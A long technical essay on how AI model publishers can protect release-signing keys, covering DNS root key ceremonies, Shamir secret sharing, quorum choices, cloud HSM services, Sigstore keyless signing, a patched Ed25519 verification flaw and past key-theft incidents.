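The last thing a ceremony produces is its record. For the ceremony of 12 November 2026, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) includes the blank and annotated scripts, footage from three audit cameras, the signing logs, the HSM's log, and the laptop's software with its digests. PTI was partway through replacing the root key, and the logs show four sets of signatures, one each for moving to the next phase, extending the current one, and backing out from either of two points. A model publisher could likewise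 certify a spare issuing key while its root key is out of the safe.

A good record includes what went wrong. PTI treats any departure from the script as an incident, and the administrator decides what to do after consulting the Internal Witness. Such departures are common, so a publisher whose records never show any may have stopped writing them down. A Crypto Officer writing for LACNIC, the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, called ceremony 57 the first without an exception in their two years in the role.

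Retiring a key also requires a ceremony. PTI keeps a replaced root key for 30 days, then deletes it from each HSM, checks that it is gone and destroys the backups. In August 2026 it destroyed two old HSMs, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) includes a certificate of their destruction.

### Unlocking an HSM, restoring a backup and approving a signature

A rule that three of five people must agree can describe very different controls. At the DNS root, three of the seven Crypto Officers at a site insert their cards to unlock an HSM that already holds the complete root key. An unlocked HSM signs what the connected computer sends, so IANA requires enough officers to stay while it is active.

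PTI prints the cards' PIN, 11223344, in its public policy, so anyone with three cards and the HSM can use the root key. The cards stay in boxes inside PTI's own safe, and the officers hold the keys to those boxes. If officers cannot attend, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) allows them to send in their keys, or PTI to drill the boxes open on camera. Enough PTI insiders working together could therefore bypass the quorum by forcing the boxes open, and the seals, cameras and witnesses are there to make sure that others would find out.

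If PTI can't copy the wrap key from a working HSM, it needs a different group to restore a backup of the root key. Five of the seven share holders must combine their shares to rebuild the wrap key, which decrypts the backup. The share holders can't recover the root key by themselves, because the encrypted backups stay in PTI's facilities.

Neither of these controls means that several people have approved a particular signature. If three employees unlock a model publisher's issuing HSM in the morning and leave it unlocked until evening, an intruder on the signing computer can get poisoned models signed, and the log will show that a proper quorum unlocked the device. To approve one signature, the holders have to compare the digest on the screen with one they obtained independently, and the HSM has to lock again after signing. For a publisher worried about key misuse, this approval matters more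 than the number of people who unlock the device.

### How Shamir's secret sharing works

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to divide a secret among N holders so that any M of them can rebuild it, while M − 1 of them learn nothing. If a publisher instead gave five people full copies of a wrap key, any of them could use it alone, and if it cut the key into five pieces, losing one piece would destroy the key. Physical locks can also require a quorum, but Shamir notes that letting any six of 11 scientists open a cabinet would take 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist.

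His method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line and three points determine a parabola. For a quorum of three, the dealer, meaning the person or device that divides the secret, chooses a random parabola whose value at x = 0 is the secret. Each holder receives the value at another point. Ding, in *Secret Sharing Schemes*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. The secret is 13, the other two coefficients are random, and all the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17:

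f(x) = 13 + 10x + 2x² (mod 17)

| Holder (x) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value before taking the remainder | 25 | 41 | 61 | 85 | 113 |
| Share | 8 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 11 |

Suppose the first three holders meet. For any parabola, the value at 0 equals three times the value at 1, minus three times the value at 2, plus the value at 3, because the terms in x and x² cancel. The holders therefore compute 3 × 8 − 3 × 7 + 10 = 13, which is the secret. Any other three holders can do the same with different multipliers.

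If only the first two holders meet, they can calculate 3 × 8 − 3 × 7 = 3, which tells them that the secret is 3 plus the third share, modulo 17. But the third share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each possibility gives a different secret. If the third share were 2, for example, the secret would be 5, and the parabola 5 + 5x + 15x² would fit both of their shares. Because the dealer chose the coefficients at random, all 17 secrets remain equally likely. For a real 256-bit key, the dealer replaces 17 with a prime number larger than any possible key. Two holders would then face about 10⁷⁷ equally likely keys, and no amount of computing power would help them identify the right one.

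The dealer can also replace the shares without changing the secret, by drawing a new random parabola that has the same value at 0. Old shares don't combine with new ones, which is useful when a holder leaves. But three old shares still work together, so the publisher has to make sure that fewer than three survive. At PTI, a departing holder instead passes the share in its sealed bag to a successor, who inspects the seal for signs of tampering.

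### Choosing M and N

Raising M makes a quorum harder to subvert but increases the risk that too few holders remain to form one. Distrust's *Quorum Key Management*, a guide from a security company, uses "bus factor" for the number of holders an organization can lose and still form a quorum (N − M), and "wrench factor" for the number an attacker would have to coerce (M). It recommends at least 2 of 3. Shamir suggests setting N to 2M − 1, as in 3 of 5, so that the secret can be recovered if any two shares are destroyed and stays safe if a thief copies two others.

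For a rough comparison, assume that each holder is absent 10% of the time and compromised with probability 1%, independently of the others:

| Quorum | Enough holders available | Enough holders compromised |
|---|---|---|
| **2 of 3** | 97.2% | 1 in 3,400 |
| **3 of 3** | 72.9% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| **3 of 5** | 99.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| **3 of 7** | 99.98% | 1 in 29,000 |
| **5 of 7** | 97.4% | 1 in 480 million |

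A 3 of 5 quorum is unavailable when three or more people are away. If each person has a 10% chance of being away, the chance that a given group of three is away while the other two people are present is 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.081%. There are ten such groups, so the chance that exactly three people are away is 0.81%. Including the cases with four or five people away brings the total to 0.86%. The same calculation with 1% in place of 10% gives the chance of compromise.

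PTI's two thresholds make sense given these figures. It has to unlock an HSM every quarter, and a threshold of 3 of 7 makes it very unlikely that too few people will attend. It should almost never need to restore the wrap key and could probably wait for absent holders, so it can use the stricter 5 of 7 for that key.

Requiring every key holder to take part is usually a mistake. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) required all three of its trustees to decrypt the result of its 2025 election, to prevent any two from colluding. One trustee lost a private key, and the association had to void the vote, as Schneier reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. heise online's *WTF* reports that two of the three keys will be enough in future.

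Lost shares also accumulate if nobody checks. Unlike a holder's absence, which may be temporary, each loss is permanent, so two losses can turn a 3 of 5 quorum into 3 of 3 without anyone noticing. PTI asks its share holders to prove every year that they still have their shares.

The figures in the table depend heavily on the holders failing independently. Suppose all five work in one office, and the whole office is unreachable 2% of the time. Availability falls from 99.1% to 97.2%, even if each person is otherwise as reliable as before. The effect on security is much larger. The holders might share an employer whose administrator can take over all their accounts and devices. If an attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of compromising that administrator, the quorum is about 100 times weaker than the table shows. A manager who can order three subordinates to sign weakens it in the same way.

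PTI reduces this risk by choosing officers and share holders from separate organizations, but a big enough event can still affect them all. According to a timeline on nog.fi, a site for Finnish network operators, the outside representatives could not travel in 2020 because of Covid, and face-to-face ceremonies resumed only in 2022. This delayed the root key replacement planned for 2021. A model publisher could spread its holders across departments and countries and add a lawyer or an outside auditor, but it should also check that they could all still meet.

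### Secret sharing and threshold signing

Secret sharing protects a key while in storage. To use the key, the holders have to rebuild it on a machine, and whoever controls that machine at that moment can copy it. Shamir's example is a device that signs company cheques. It accepts cards from any three executives, builds a temporary copy of the signing key and destroys it afterwards. Distrust rebuilds its secret on a computer with no network connection, and PTI rebuilds its wrap key inside an HSM, but in both cases the complete secret still exists in one place.

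Threshold signing avoids this. Each holder uses their own share to compute part of a signature, and anyone can combine enough parts into a complete one. The shares from the earlier example can illustrate this with a very simple scheme, in which the signature is the secret times the digest, modulo 17. If the secret is 13 and the digest is 5, the signature is 65 modulo 17, which is 14.

1. The first holder computes 3 × 8 × 5 = 120, which leaves 1.
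2. The second holder computes −3 × 7 × 5 = −105, which leaves 14.
3. The third holder computes 10 × 5 = 50, which leaves 16.
4. The parts add up to 31, which leaves 14. This is the right signature, and nobody had to compute 13.

This toy scheme is insecure because anyone could divide the signature by the digest and recover the secret. Real schemes combine the parts in a similar way but use operations that nobody can feasibly reverse. The holders can also create their shares jointly, so that the complete key never exists.

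Threshold signing also ties each holder's consent to one digest, which unlocking an HSM does not, but the holders still have to know what the digest represents. Users still verify an ordinary signature with a single public key, but the publisher has to run more complicated software. ECDSA, the usual choice for signing models, is awkward to split among holders because its formula divides by a fresh secret number, and they have to exchange extra messages to compute the result together. Ordinary HSMs are also generally designed to hold a whole key. For a root key that signs once a year in a guarded room, an HSM with a 3 of 5 unlocking rule is probably easier to get right. Threshold signing is more attractive when the holders live far apart or don't trust any one machine.

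### Carrying digests to an offline key

A publisher can keep its issuing key offline as well, because only the digest has to reach the HSM. The *Signing Guide* from OpenTitan, an open-source project for security chips, describes how this works for firmware. Engineers build the firmware and insert the public key and other details that the chip will check. They compute a SHA-256 digest of each finished file and take the digests to a secure facility, where a signing ceremony produces detached signatures (signatures in separate files). They bring the signatures back and attach them to the firmware, and the chip checks the result when it starts.

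OpenTitan uses a ceremony for only some of its signing. Engineers sign firmware for test and development chips with personal USB tokens, and one set of validation builds uses a key in Google's cloud key service. The guide also includes a practice run of the offline procedure with public test keys and no HSM.

For the 1 TB model in the earlier example, the same routine might go like this:

1. Two employees separately hash the 80 files on different computers, build the manifest and compare its digest. Both print the 64-character result.
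2. They take the printouts and a disc with the digest to a locked room, where a laptop starts from a disc that the group has already checked.
3. The group confirms the serial number of the issuing HSM and the number on its bag against the last record.
4. The quorum holders compare the digest on the screen with both printouts. Three of the five then unlock the HSM.
5. The HSM signs the digest and locks again. A witness confirms that its log shows exactly one new signature.
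6. The group reseals the HSM and signs the script. An employee carries the signature out and combines it with the manifest and the issuing key's certificate.
7. Someone who took no part in the signing verifies the whole model against the root certificate before the publisher uploads it.

The root key stays in its safe throughout. The OpenSSF tool normally hashes the files and contacts the HSM in a single run, so the publisher would probably need its own short program to split these steps between two computers. Alternatively, the publisher could bring the weights into the room on a drive and hash them again there. The holders would then know that the digest matches those files without relying on the computers outside.

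The two employees in step 1 need independent sources for the files. If both hash the same copy on a shared server and an intruder has already swapped one shard, their digests will match and everyone in the room will approve the altered model. One of them should hash the copy that the training team saved when it finished the model, or the copy that the safety testers evaluated.

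## Keeping the release key in a cloud key service

A ceremony for every signature suits a publisher that releases two or three models a year, but one that releases every month may prefer to rent HSMs from a cloud provider. Many organizations already sign firmware, operating systems and applications this way, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

Renting a cloud key service gives the publisher certified hardware immediately. AWS's key management service (KMS) runs on HSMs validated at FIPS 140-3 level 3, while the CA/Browser Forum asks software vendors only for level 2. KMS first reached level 3 in May 2023, which the consultancy Encryption Consulting says removed a common reason for renting a dedicated device instead.

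The provider also keeps the key on several HSMs. Microsoft's *Secure your Azure Managed HSM deployment* gives a combined availability of 99.99% for customers who extend their HSM to a second region, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year. A publisher that signs 12 times a year could easily wait a day for an outage to end, so the main benefit is that one broken device cannot destroy the key.

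Access rules are probably the biggest practical gain from a cloud key service. A publisher can restrict its release pipeline, the automated system that builds and publishes each model, to signing with one key. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, the pipeline can log in through a managed identity, whose credentials Azure renews automatically, so the build computer holds no PIN for an intruder to find. Google Cloud's *Cloud HSM architecture* argues that standard access rules are less prone to mistakes than a custom HSM setup. Google sells the service, but the claim is plausible for a publisher with no HSM specialist.

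### One signing request

For the 1 TB release in the earlier example, the pipeline and the provider would do the following:

1. The pipeline hashes the 80 files, writes the manifest and logs in to the cloud provider.
2. It sends the manifest's 32-byte digest, along with the name of the key and the signature algorithm.
3. The service checks whether this account may sign with this key. AWS's *Asymmetric keys in Amazon KMS* lists three places where a customer can set such permissions: a policy attached to the key, policies attached to users, and grants.
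4. An HSM computes the 64-byte signature, and the service returns it.
5. The service writes a log entry showing which account used the key and when.

Step 5 depends on the logging settings. AWS lets customers audit every use of a key. Google always logs administrative changes but makes logging of key use optional, according to Tutorials Dojo's *Google Cloud Key Management Service*. Azure customers have to switch on audit logging. A publisher that overlooked these settings could have a full record of who changed the key's settings but no record of what anyone signed. The log entry for a signature may also omit the digest, so the pipeline should keep its own list of the digests it sent.

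An intruder who takes over the pipeline can swap a weight file before step 1, or log in with the pipeline's credentials and send a digest of their own. Attackers have often stolen such credentials from build systems. Either request passes the check in step 3, and the log attributes the signature to the pipeline. The publisher would notice only by comparing the log with its list of releases.

An administrator's account is more dangerous. Whoever controls it can grant themselves permission to sign, sign a release, revoke the permission and switch off the optional logs. They can also delete the key. Google Cloud's *Cloud KMS release notes* give a default delay of 30 days before a key is permanently destroyed. If a publisher releases on the first of each month, a deletion scheduled just after the January release will destroy the key before anyone tries to sign the February one. The publisher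 therefore needs an alert for scheduled deletions.

### Checking a signature without a cloud account

NVIDIA's *Artifact Verification* explains how users can check signatures made with a cloud-held key. It covers AICR, a command-line tool that produces bundles of deployment files. AICR can sign these bundles with a key in AWS, Google Cloud or Azure. NVIDIA offers this option for environments where keyless signing isn't possible. The bundles don't contain model weights, so the document isn't evidence of how NVIDIA holds the key for its models.

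Users can verify a bundle by giving AICR the key's cloud address, but this requires a login with that provider. Alternatively, someone with access can export the public key once, and everyone else can check signatures against the saved file. For a public model release, only the saved file is practical. It also protects users if an attacker later puts a different key at the cloud address.

Even then, AICR still depends partly on outside services. By default, it also checks that the signature appears in Rekor, Sigstore's public log. The proof is stored in the bundle, but the user's computer must have already downloaded Sigstore's root keys, and AICR cannot yet skip this check.

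### What AWS, Google Cloud and Azure offer

In a shared service, many customers keep keys in HSMs that the provider administers. A dedicated service reserves part of several HSMs for one customer. Azure Managed HSM is also dedicated, but the customer holds the material needed to rebuild it after a disaster. The prices below are for one elliptic-curve signing key in an HSM.

| Service | Can the private key leave? | What a quorum can control | Post-quantum signatures | Monthly price |
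|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AWS KMS** (shared) | Not in readable form | Nothing built in | ML-DSA | About $1 |
| **Google Cloud HSM** (shared) | Not in readable form | Nothing built in | None in an HSM | $2.50 |
| **Azure Key Vault Premium** (shared) | Only as an encrypted backup | Nothing built in | None listed | $5 |
| **Google Single-tenant Cloud HSM** (dedicated) | Not in readable form | Administration, but not signing | None | $3,500 |
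| **Azure Managed HSM** (customer-held recovery) | Only as an encrypted backup | Recovery, but not signing | None listed | About $2,340 |

Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service pricing* lists hourly rates, which come to these amounts over a 730-hour month. Infisical, which sells software for storing secrets, reports the $5 for Azure's shared service, and CostBench's *Azure Key Vault pricing verification* confirmed the Managed HSM rate of $3.20 an hour in June 2026. AWS has long charged $1 a month per key. At Google's higher rate of $0.15 per 10,000 operations, signing monthly releases for a year costs far less than a cent.

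AWS also rents dedicated HSMs through a service called CloudHSM. Customers can allow keys to be exported from these HSMs in encrypted form, and AWS has published instructions for moving signing keys from CloudHSM into KMS.

A publisher that creates its key inside one provider's service generally can't move it to another. All three providers accept keys created elsewhere, so a publisher could generate the key in its own HSM and import a copy. It would then have to guard the original as well.

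Google can also forward signing requests to an HSM outside its cloud, for $3 a month plus the cost of the hardware. Azure's version doesn't suit release signing because it is limited to protecting stored data, according to Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview*.

The providers differ most on post-quantum signatures. The US standards agency NIST published two general-purpose schemes in 2024, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. AWS added ML-DSA to KMS in June 2025 (AWS, 2025) and protects these keys in level 3 HSMs. Google made both schemes generally available in July 2026 but lists them only for keys held in software, so a publisher using Google Cloud has to choose between an HSM and a post-quantum signature. Azure lists only RSA and elliptic-curve keys. *Key Vault* (Miller, 2023), an analyst's note updated in August 2026, describes Azure's service as largely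 in maintenance mode, so customers may have to wait for post-quantum support.

ML-DSA also changes what the pipeline sends. AWS accepts messages of up to 4 KB, but the example manifest is about 10 KB, so the pipeline computes a 64-byte value, μ, from the manifest and the public key and sends that instead. Etemad explains in *Future-proofing data integrity* (2026) that including the public key prevents an attacker from reusing the value with a different key. The signature verifies as if the HSM had received the whole manifest, so users need no special software for this step.

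### Keeping approval out of the administrator's reach

A publisher can add its own approval step to any of these services, for example by making the pipeline wait until two employees approve. If that rule is a setting in the same cloud account as the key, it still restricts other employees, but an account administrator can remove it, sign a model alone and then restore it.

The cheapest remedy is to put the key in a separate cloud account. The account has few administrators, none of whom has a role in building models, and the build team's administrators cannot change its rules. An approval system in this account checks that two people have agreed before it requests a signature. An intruder who controls the pipeline can then ask for a signature but cannot approve it. The separation protects the key much less if one company administrator can reset everyone's passwords in both accounts.

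Google's dedicated service adds a control key for each quorum member. The publisher creates these keys, preferably on physical tokens, and Google never holds them. Google Cloud's *Create and manage a Single-tenant Cloud HSM instance* requires at least three members and two approvals, and the publisher cannot change the number of approvals later. To make a change, one person proposes it, the quorum members sign challenges with their control keys, and someone carries it out within 24 hours of the proposal.

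This procedure covers adding members, replacing control keys, and disabling, refreshing or deleting the dedicated HSM. It doesn't cover creating or using a signing key, so someone with ordinary permission to sign can sign a poisoned model without involving the quorum. It also doesn't stop someone from destroying the keys by deleting the surrounding cloud project, so Google Cloud's *Single-tenant Cloud HSM overview* recommends a separate lock on the project.

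The quorum's members also have to approve a refresh at least every 120 days, or the HSM stops working. Over ten years, that means at least 30 refreshes. If too many control keys are lost, Google cannot restore access.

Azure Managed HSM uses its quorum for recovery. The customer supplies at least three public keys and downloads an encrypted file called the security domain, which is needed to rebuild the HSM. Azure splits the file's encryption key using Shamir's method, so that a chosen number of the matching private keys are needed to open the file. According to Microsoft's announcement of external keys, this means no one can act alone.

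Microsoft's guide to the security domain describes a way around this. Anyone with the Managed HSM Administrator role can download the file again under a new set of keys, and a dishonest administrator could generate all of those keys personally. With the file and a backup of the release key, they could rebuild the HSM under their own control and sign there. This would amount to key theft, even though the key never left an HSM in readable form. Microsoft recommends setting alerts for these downloads and granting administrator rights only temporarily. A publisher should also require a second person to approve each grant.

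AWS CloudHSM comes closer to controlling signatures, because when users create a key they own, they can set how many users must approve before anyone uses it. Another option is a key service from a separate company. Fortanix's service can require a quorum for sensitive operations such as exporting a key, according to its *Group Quorum Policy*.

### An offline root above a cloud-held key

A publisher can also limit the damage by making the cloud key an issuing key and keeping the root offline. An intruder who controls the cloud account can misuse the issuing key but cannot certify another one. If the publisher changes providers, it uses the root to certify a key at the new provider, and users keep the same root.

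The root has to be outside the cloud account for this to work. AWS News' *Post-quantum (ML-DSA) code signing with AWS Private CA and AWS KMS* (2025) describes a similar hierarchy in which users need only the root certificate, not an AWS login, to check a signature. But that example also creates the root in AWS, so an administrator with enough access to the root could certify a key of their own.

For a publisher with monthly releases, one ceremony a year is enough. In ten years it would hold ten planned ceremonies for 120 releases. Each ceremony would go as follows:

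1. An administrator creates a new issuing key in Google's shared HSM service. A different administrator creates a spare in Azure, under a separate company login.
2. Each administrator exports a certificate request, which contains the public key. Staff check the evidence that each key is in an HSM. Google provides a signed attestation, while for a key in Azure's shared service they may have to rely on the account's settings.
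3. Three of the five quorum holders unlock the root HSM, compare the digests of both requests with printed copies, and have the root sign two certificates that last 15 months.
4. The publisher switches to the new key and destroys the previous year's. The extra three months allow for a postponed ceremony.

The monthly work then needs no ceremony:

1. The pipeline builds the manifest. An employee hashes the training team's saved copy of the model on another computer.
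2. Two approvers compare the digests and allow one signature.
3. The cloud HSM signs. The pipeline obtains a timestamp from an outside authority and adds it, with the certificate, to the signature file.
4. Someone else verifies the release against the root certificate and checks that the log shows exactly one new signature.

The cloud keys would cost about $35 a year: $30 for Google's key and about $5 for the spare. The spare costs less because Microsoft charges for an HSM-protected key only if it has been used in the previous 30 days (*Key Vault pricing*). Google's dedicated service would cost $42,000 a year and still not require a quorum for signatures, so the offline root is a better use of this publisher's money.

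Suppose an intruder takes over the Google account in July and signs a poisoned model. The publisher has made seven releases under that year's certificate, but the signing log lists eight signatures. If the log is stored where the intruder couldn't change it, the publisher can lock the intruder out and warn users against the bad digest. If the log is unreliable, the publisher revokes the certificate and re-signs the seven releases with the spare key, so it doesn't need an emergency key ceremony.

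Users who miss the revocation notice remain exposed until the certificate expires, or longer if the intruder also obtained a timestamp for the poisoned model. Publishers should therefore give offline users a list of approved digests, signed at the annual ceremony, to check older releases against.

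## Signing without a durable key

An issuing key with a 15-month certificate is useful to a thief for up to 15 months. Keyless signing cuts that period to minutes by making a new key for each release and discarding it straight afterwards. Sigstore's *Security model* objects to long-lived certificates because they depend on users not losing their private key and nobody stealing it.

Supporters of keyless signing say it does more than protect against key theft. A publisher with no stored key needs no HSM, safe, backup or quorum, and can't lose the key. Every signature also goes into a public log, which the publisher can check against its list of releases. An HSM's audit log allows the same check, but even a forger who controls the company's computers can't erase an entry from the public log. The public log also dates each signature independently, which helps users tell genuine releases from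 backdated fakes.

The log doesn't require keyless signing, however. NVIDIA's AICR tool records signatures made with cloud-held keys in the same log by default. Keyless signing's only unique benefit is that it leaves no private key to steal, guard or lose.

### How Sigstore signs a model

Sigstore runs a certificate authority called Fulcio and a public signature log called Rekor. Sigstore's *Threat Model* describes how they work together. For the 1 TB release in the earlier example, the steps are:

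1. The pipeline hashes the 80 files and writes the manifest. It should finish this before requesting a certificate, because hashing a terabyte can take longer than the certificate lasts.
2. An employee logs in to an identity provider, or the pipeline logs in with its own identity. The provider returns a token, a short signed statement of who logged in.
3. The signing tool creates a key pair in the computer's memory. The private key never reaches the disk or Sigstore's servers.
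4. The tool sends the public key and the token to Fulcio. Fulcio checks the token, records a certificate in a public certificate log and returns it. The certificate ties the public key to the account for about ten minutes.
5. The tool signs the manifest with the private key.
6. It sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, which logs them and returns a signed statement of the time. A separate timestamp authority can also supply the time.
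7. The tool discards the private key. It saves the manifest, signature, certificate and evidence of the time in the signature file.

A user who checks the model a year later has to specify the account and identity provider they expect. Their software confirms that Fulcio issued the certificate to that account, that the signature is valid, and that the recorded signing time falls within the certificate's ten-minute validity period. The certificate expired long ago, but it only had to be valid at the time of signing. The software then hashes the 80 files as usual.

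An intruder who takes over the publisher's account can follow the same steps to get a valid certificate. This is key misuse, and discarding earlier keys does not prevent it. Sigstore recommends two-factor login for every signing account but cannot check whether an account uses it.

Sigstore's log records a rogue insider's signature on a model, but users will accept that model until someone at the company notices the entry and warns them. When Sigstore launched the model-signing tool, it overstated this protection by saying that the log stops a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them. Its security model is more accurate and makes signers responsible for watching the log for certificates issued in their name, which they can do with Sigstore's free program, `rekor-monitor`.

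### CoSAI's and Red Hat's objections to traditional signing

CoSAI argues only briefly against long-lived keys. It warns that they can leak and let attackers sign malicious files, and it calls short-lived certificates an emerging standard. Its one example is SolarWinds, which was a case of key misuse rather than a leak. Keyless signing wouldn't have helped, because the company's system would still have obtained a fresh certificate and signed the malicious code.

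CoSAI also doesn't tell publishers to give up durable keys. It recommends the OMS format partly because that format works with both kinds of signing, and CoSAI's case study is of NVIDIA, which has a durable signing identity.

Red Hat argues that traditional signing works badly for models because of the size of what is signed, not the lifetime of the key. It compares models with operating-system images, which vendors sign as a single file, usually no larger than about 6 GB. A model's weight files often run to tens of gigabytes each. A manifest avoids the problems of signing such a large package, however long the signing key lasts. Red Hat argues for keyless signing because it considers the process simpler than using GPG, an older signing program whose users manage their own keys.

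### What practitioners think of Sigstore

For *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), Kalu, Chen and colleagues interviewed 17 security practitioners from 13 companies, for about 50 minutes each, to learn how convenient Sigstore is in practice. Thirteen of the practitioners said their organizations used Sigstore, and the other four said theirs used internal tools or older signing systems.

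Eight people mentioned ease of use, the most common advantage. Four liked signing with an existing account, three valued the short-lived keys, and three valued the public log. The main difficulties were the log's constraints (slow service or limits on the number of signatures) and poor documentation, each raised by six people.

Some of these difficulties matter little for model releases. A publisher that signs once a month won't reach a limit that affects companies signing thousands of builds. Five people found the log unsuitable for private use. That is less of a problem for a model that anyone may download, although a log entry could reveal a release before its announcement.

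Offline checking matters more. One practitioner's company hadn't adopted Rekor because its isolated machines couldn't confirm that a signature was in the log. The OpenSSF tool now stores proof of the log entry beside the model, but an isolated machine still needs a copy of Sigstore's public keys, as it does with AICR.

The participants said very little about monitoring the logs. Kalu and colleagues suggest that practitioners either don't do it yet or don't realize how important it is. This weakens the case for keyless signing considerably, because people can use a public record of every signature to catch forgeries only if they read it.

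The study identifies problems better than it measures how common they are. The researchers found participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and some participants' companies had helped build Sigstore. One researcher, Santiago Torres-Arias, was among the first five holders of Sigstore's root keys. A follow-up survey could have reached a wider group, but it produced only seven usable responses after five months of requests. The interviews also can't show whether companies that use Sigstore suffer fewer thefts or forged releases.

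### The durable keys behind Sigstore

Fulcio needs a long-lived key to sign its ten-minute certificates, and Rekor needs another to sign its log. Users need the matching public keys, so Sigstore distributes them through a *trust root*, a set of files signed by a group of keyholders. Keyless signing therefore lets the publisher work without a durable key, but it relies on several that Sigstore maintains. According to Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions*, Sigstore also signs new versions of Fulcio, Rekor and the signing tool cosign with a release key whose public half is distributed through the trust root.

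The trust root began with a key ceremony planned for 18 June 2021, which Sigstore's *A New Kind of Trust Root* announced as a live-streamed event. Five people from Red Hat, Google, New York University and Purdue University were to create keys on hardware tokens and all sign the first root file. Viewers would check the signatures and spread copies of the file, making it harder to replace later.

Changes to the trust root now need signatures from three of the five keyholders. Sigstore has also replaced the live event with a review on GitHub, using software that Kukkonen (2024), in *Rewriting root signing*, presented to Sigstore's users. The manuals for Sigstore's keyholders and maintainers describe the procedure:

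1. A maintainer proposes a change, such as a new certificate for Fulcio. The system opens a public page for it and names the keyholders who need to act.
2. Each keyholder reads the explanation and checks that the changed files make sense.
3. The keyholder signs the change with a YubiKey and submits the signature through GitHub.
4. Once enough keyholders have signed, the system accepts the change, adds routine signatures from an online key and publishes the new files.

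Keyholders do this two or three times a year and have to be available for emergencies in between. The online key signs much more often. In Sigstore's *root-signing-staging*, the test version of the system, a new signature is due at least every three days. Frequent signatures let users' software detect when an attacker is supplying old files to hide a revoked key.

Each Sigstore keyholder signs a particular change with a separate key, whereas PTI's officers unlock a single key for the DNS root. Users' software counts the Sigstore signatures, so no machine ever holds a key that could change the trust root on its own. Sigstore's arrangement is also much cheaper, since nobody has to travel or guard a room.

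The weak point is the keyholders' computers. Sigstore's threat model describes the root keys as offline, but a keyholder plugs the YubiKey into a computer that is connected to GitHub. A YubiKey has no screen, so malware could display the proposed change while getting a different one signed. An attacker would have to do this to three keyholders, and the false change would have to escape notice in a public repository.

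Sigstore's threat model also sets out what an attacker could do by taking over each part of the system:

| What the attacker controls | What they can do | How to recover |
|---|---|---|
| **A publisher's account** | Sign as that publisher | The publisher regains the account and warns users about the false signatures in the log. |
| **Rekor** | Give signatures false dates or deny that valid ones exist | The root keyholders replace Rekor's key. Users may have to distrust earlier dates. |
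| **Fulcio** | Sign as any publisher | The root keyholders revoke Fulcio's key. |
| **The trust root** | Impersonate Fulcio and Rekor, and so sign as any publisher | Sigstore can't recover without regaining control of the root keys. |

If someone steals a publisher's own root key, only that publisher's users are at risk. Sigstore's trust root protects every publisher that uses the service, so it is a more valuable target, but it is also better protected than most publishers could arrange. When the keyholders revoke a key, they can record when the compromise happened, so that earlier legitimate signatures remain valid.

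Even a planned change to the trust root can stop older verification software from working. Before one update, Sigstore warned that versions of cosign older than 2.2.0 would not be able to load the new files. Users of keyless signing therefore have to keep their verification software current, although they don't have to install a new root for each publisher.

### The certificate that outlived its ten minutes

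In November 2026, the software-security company Chainguard found a way to keep using one of Sigstore's ten-minute certificates indefinitely. The flaw combined a weakness in how Sigstore checked public keys with the way it used timestamps. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* and Sigstore's advisory GHSA-2j42-fv92-333f describe the flaw.

The first part involves Ed25519, a common signature scheme based on points on an elliptic curve. A public key is a point A, and a signature consists of a point R and a number S, which take up 32 bytes each. To check a signature, the software computes a number h from R, A and the message, then tests whether

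S·B = R + h·A

where B is a fixed point that everyone uses. Normally, only someone with the private key can find an S that works for a given message.

But every such curve has an *identity point*, which acts like zero in addition, so any multiple of it is also the identity point. If A is the identity point, h·A drops out and the test becomes S·B = R. The message affects only h, so it no longer affects the test. Setting S to 0 and R to the identity point passes the test for every message, so a single 64-byte signature is valid for any model.

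Sigstore should have rejected the identity point as a public key but accepted it. An attacker could therefore have done the following:

1. Steal one login token from a publisher and use it to get a certificate for the identity point.
2. Obtain a timestamp for the 64-byte signature before the certificate expires.
3. Months later, attach the same signature, certificate and timestamp to a poisoned model.

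The timestamp in step 3 is genuine, but it proves only when the signature existed. That is enough with an ordinary key, because each signature is valid for only one message. Here the old signature is also valid for a model that didn't exist when the attacker obtained the timestamp.

The attacker would have gained almost everything that a stolen release key offers, including the ability to sign on any computer without logging in again. Discarding the private key didn't prevent this, because the attacker could forge signatures without one. A publisher that monitored the certificate log could have noticed the unexpected certificate, but the log entry wouldn't have shown which models the attacker signed later.

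Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes for their Go, Rust and Python software the same day. Chainguard published its account on 3 December. The company found the flaw with an AI security product that it sells, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but the mathematics is easy to check. The fixes don't protect someone who verifies models with an old copy of the software, so they have to reach each user, as a revocation notice does.

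Short-lived certificates therefore limit the damage only if the software, which can have bugs, enforces the ten-minute limit correctly. Deleting the key does not enforce it. If Sigstore had rejected the identity point, the thief in this example could have signed only until the stolen token and the certificate expired.

The same kind of error can also affect durable keys. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-54787* (2026), an entry in a Croatian list of software flaws, describes one in sigstore-go, Sigstore's library for Go. Before version 1.2.1, the library didn't check whether a publisher's long-lived key had expired when it was used to sign. To exploit this, an attacker needed the expired private key, which a publisher could have kept in an HSM and destroyed on retirement. The Ed25519 attack required only one stolen login token.

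## What hardware custody has and has not prevented

The main argument for an HSM is that an intruder cannot copy the key. The public evidence comes from other kinds of signing key, because few model publishers have held a release key for long. In three of the six incidents below, attackers obtained a key, and in two others they got valid signatures or certificates without stealing one. In the sixth, at OpenAI, malware reached a signing key but probably did not take it.

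| Incident | Where the key was | What the attacker got | Would an HSM have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MSI, 2023** | In files with the company's source code | Keys for signing PC firmware | Yes |
| **Microsoft, 2023** | In a signing system meant to be isolated | A key for signing login tokens | Probably |
| **Keystone, 2026** | Undisclosed, with copies in every device sold | The key that proves a device is genuine | Only for the company's own copy |
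| **Red Hat, 2008** | One key on a disk, another in HSMs | Signatures on altered software | No |
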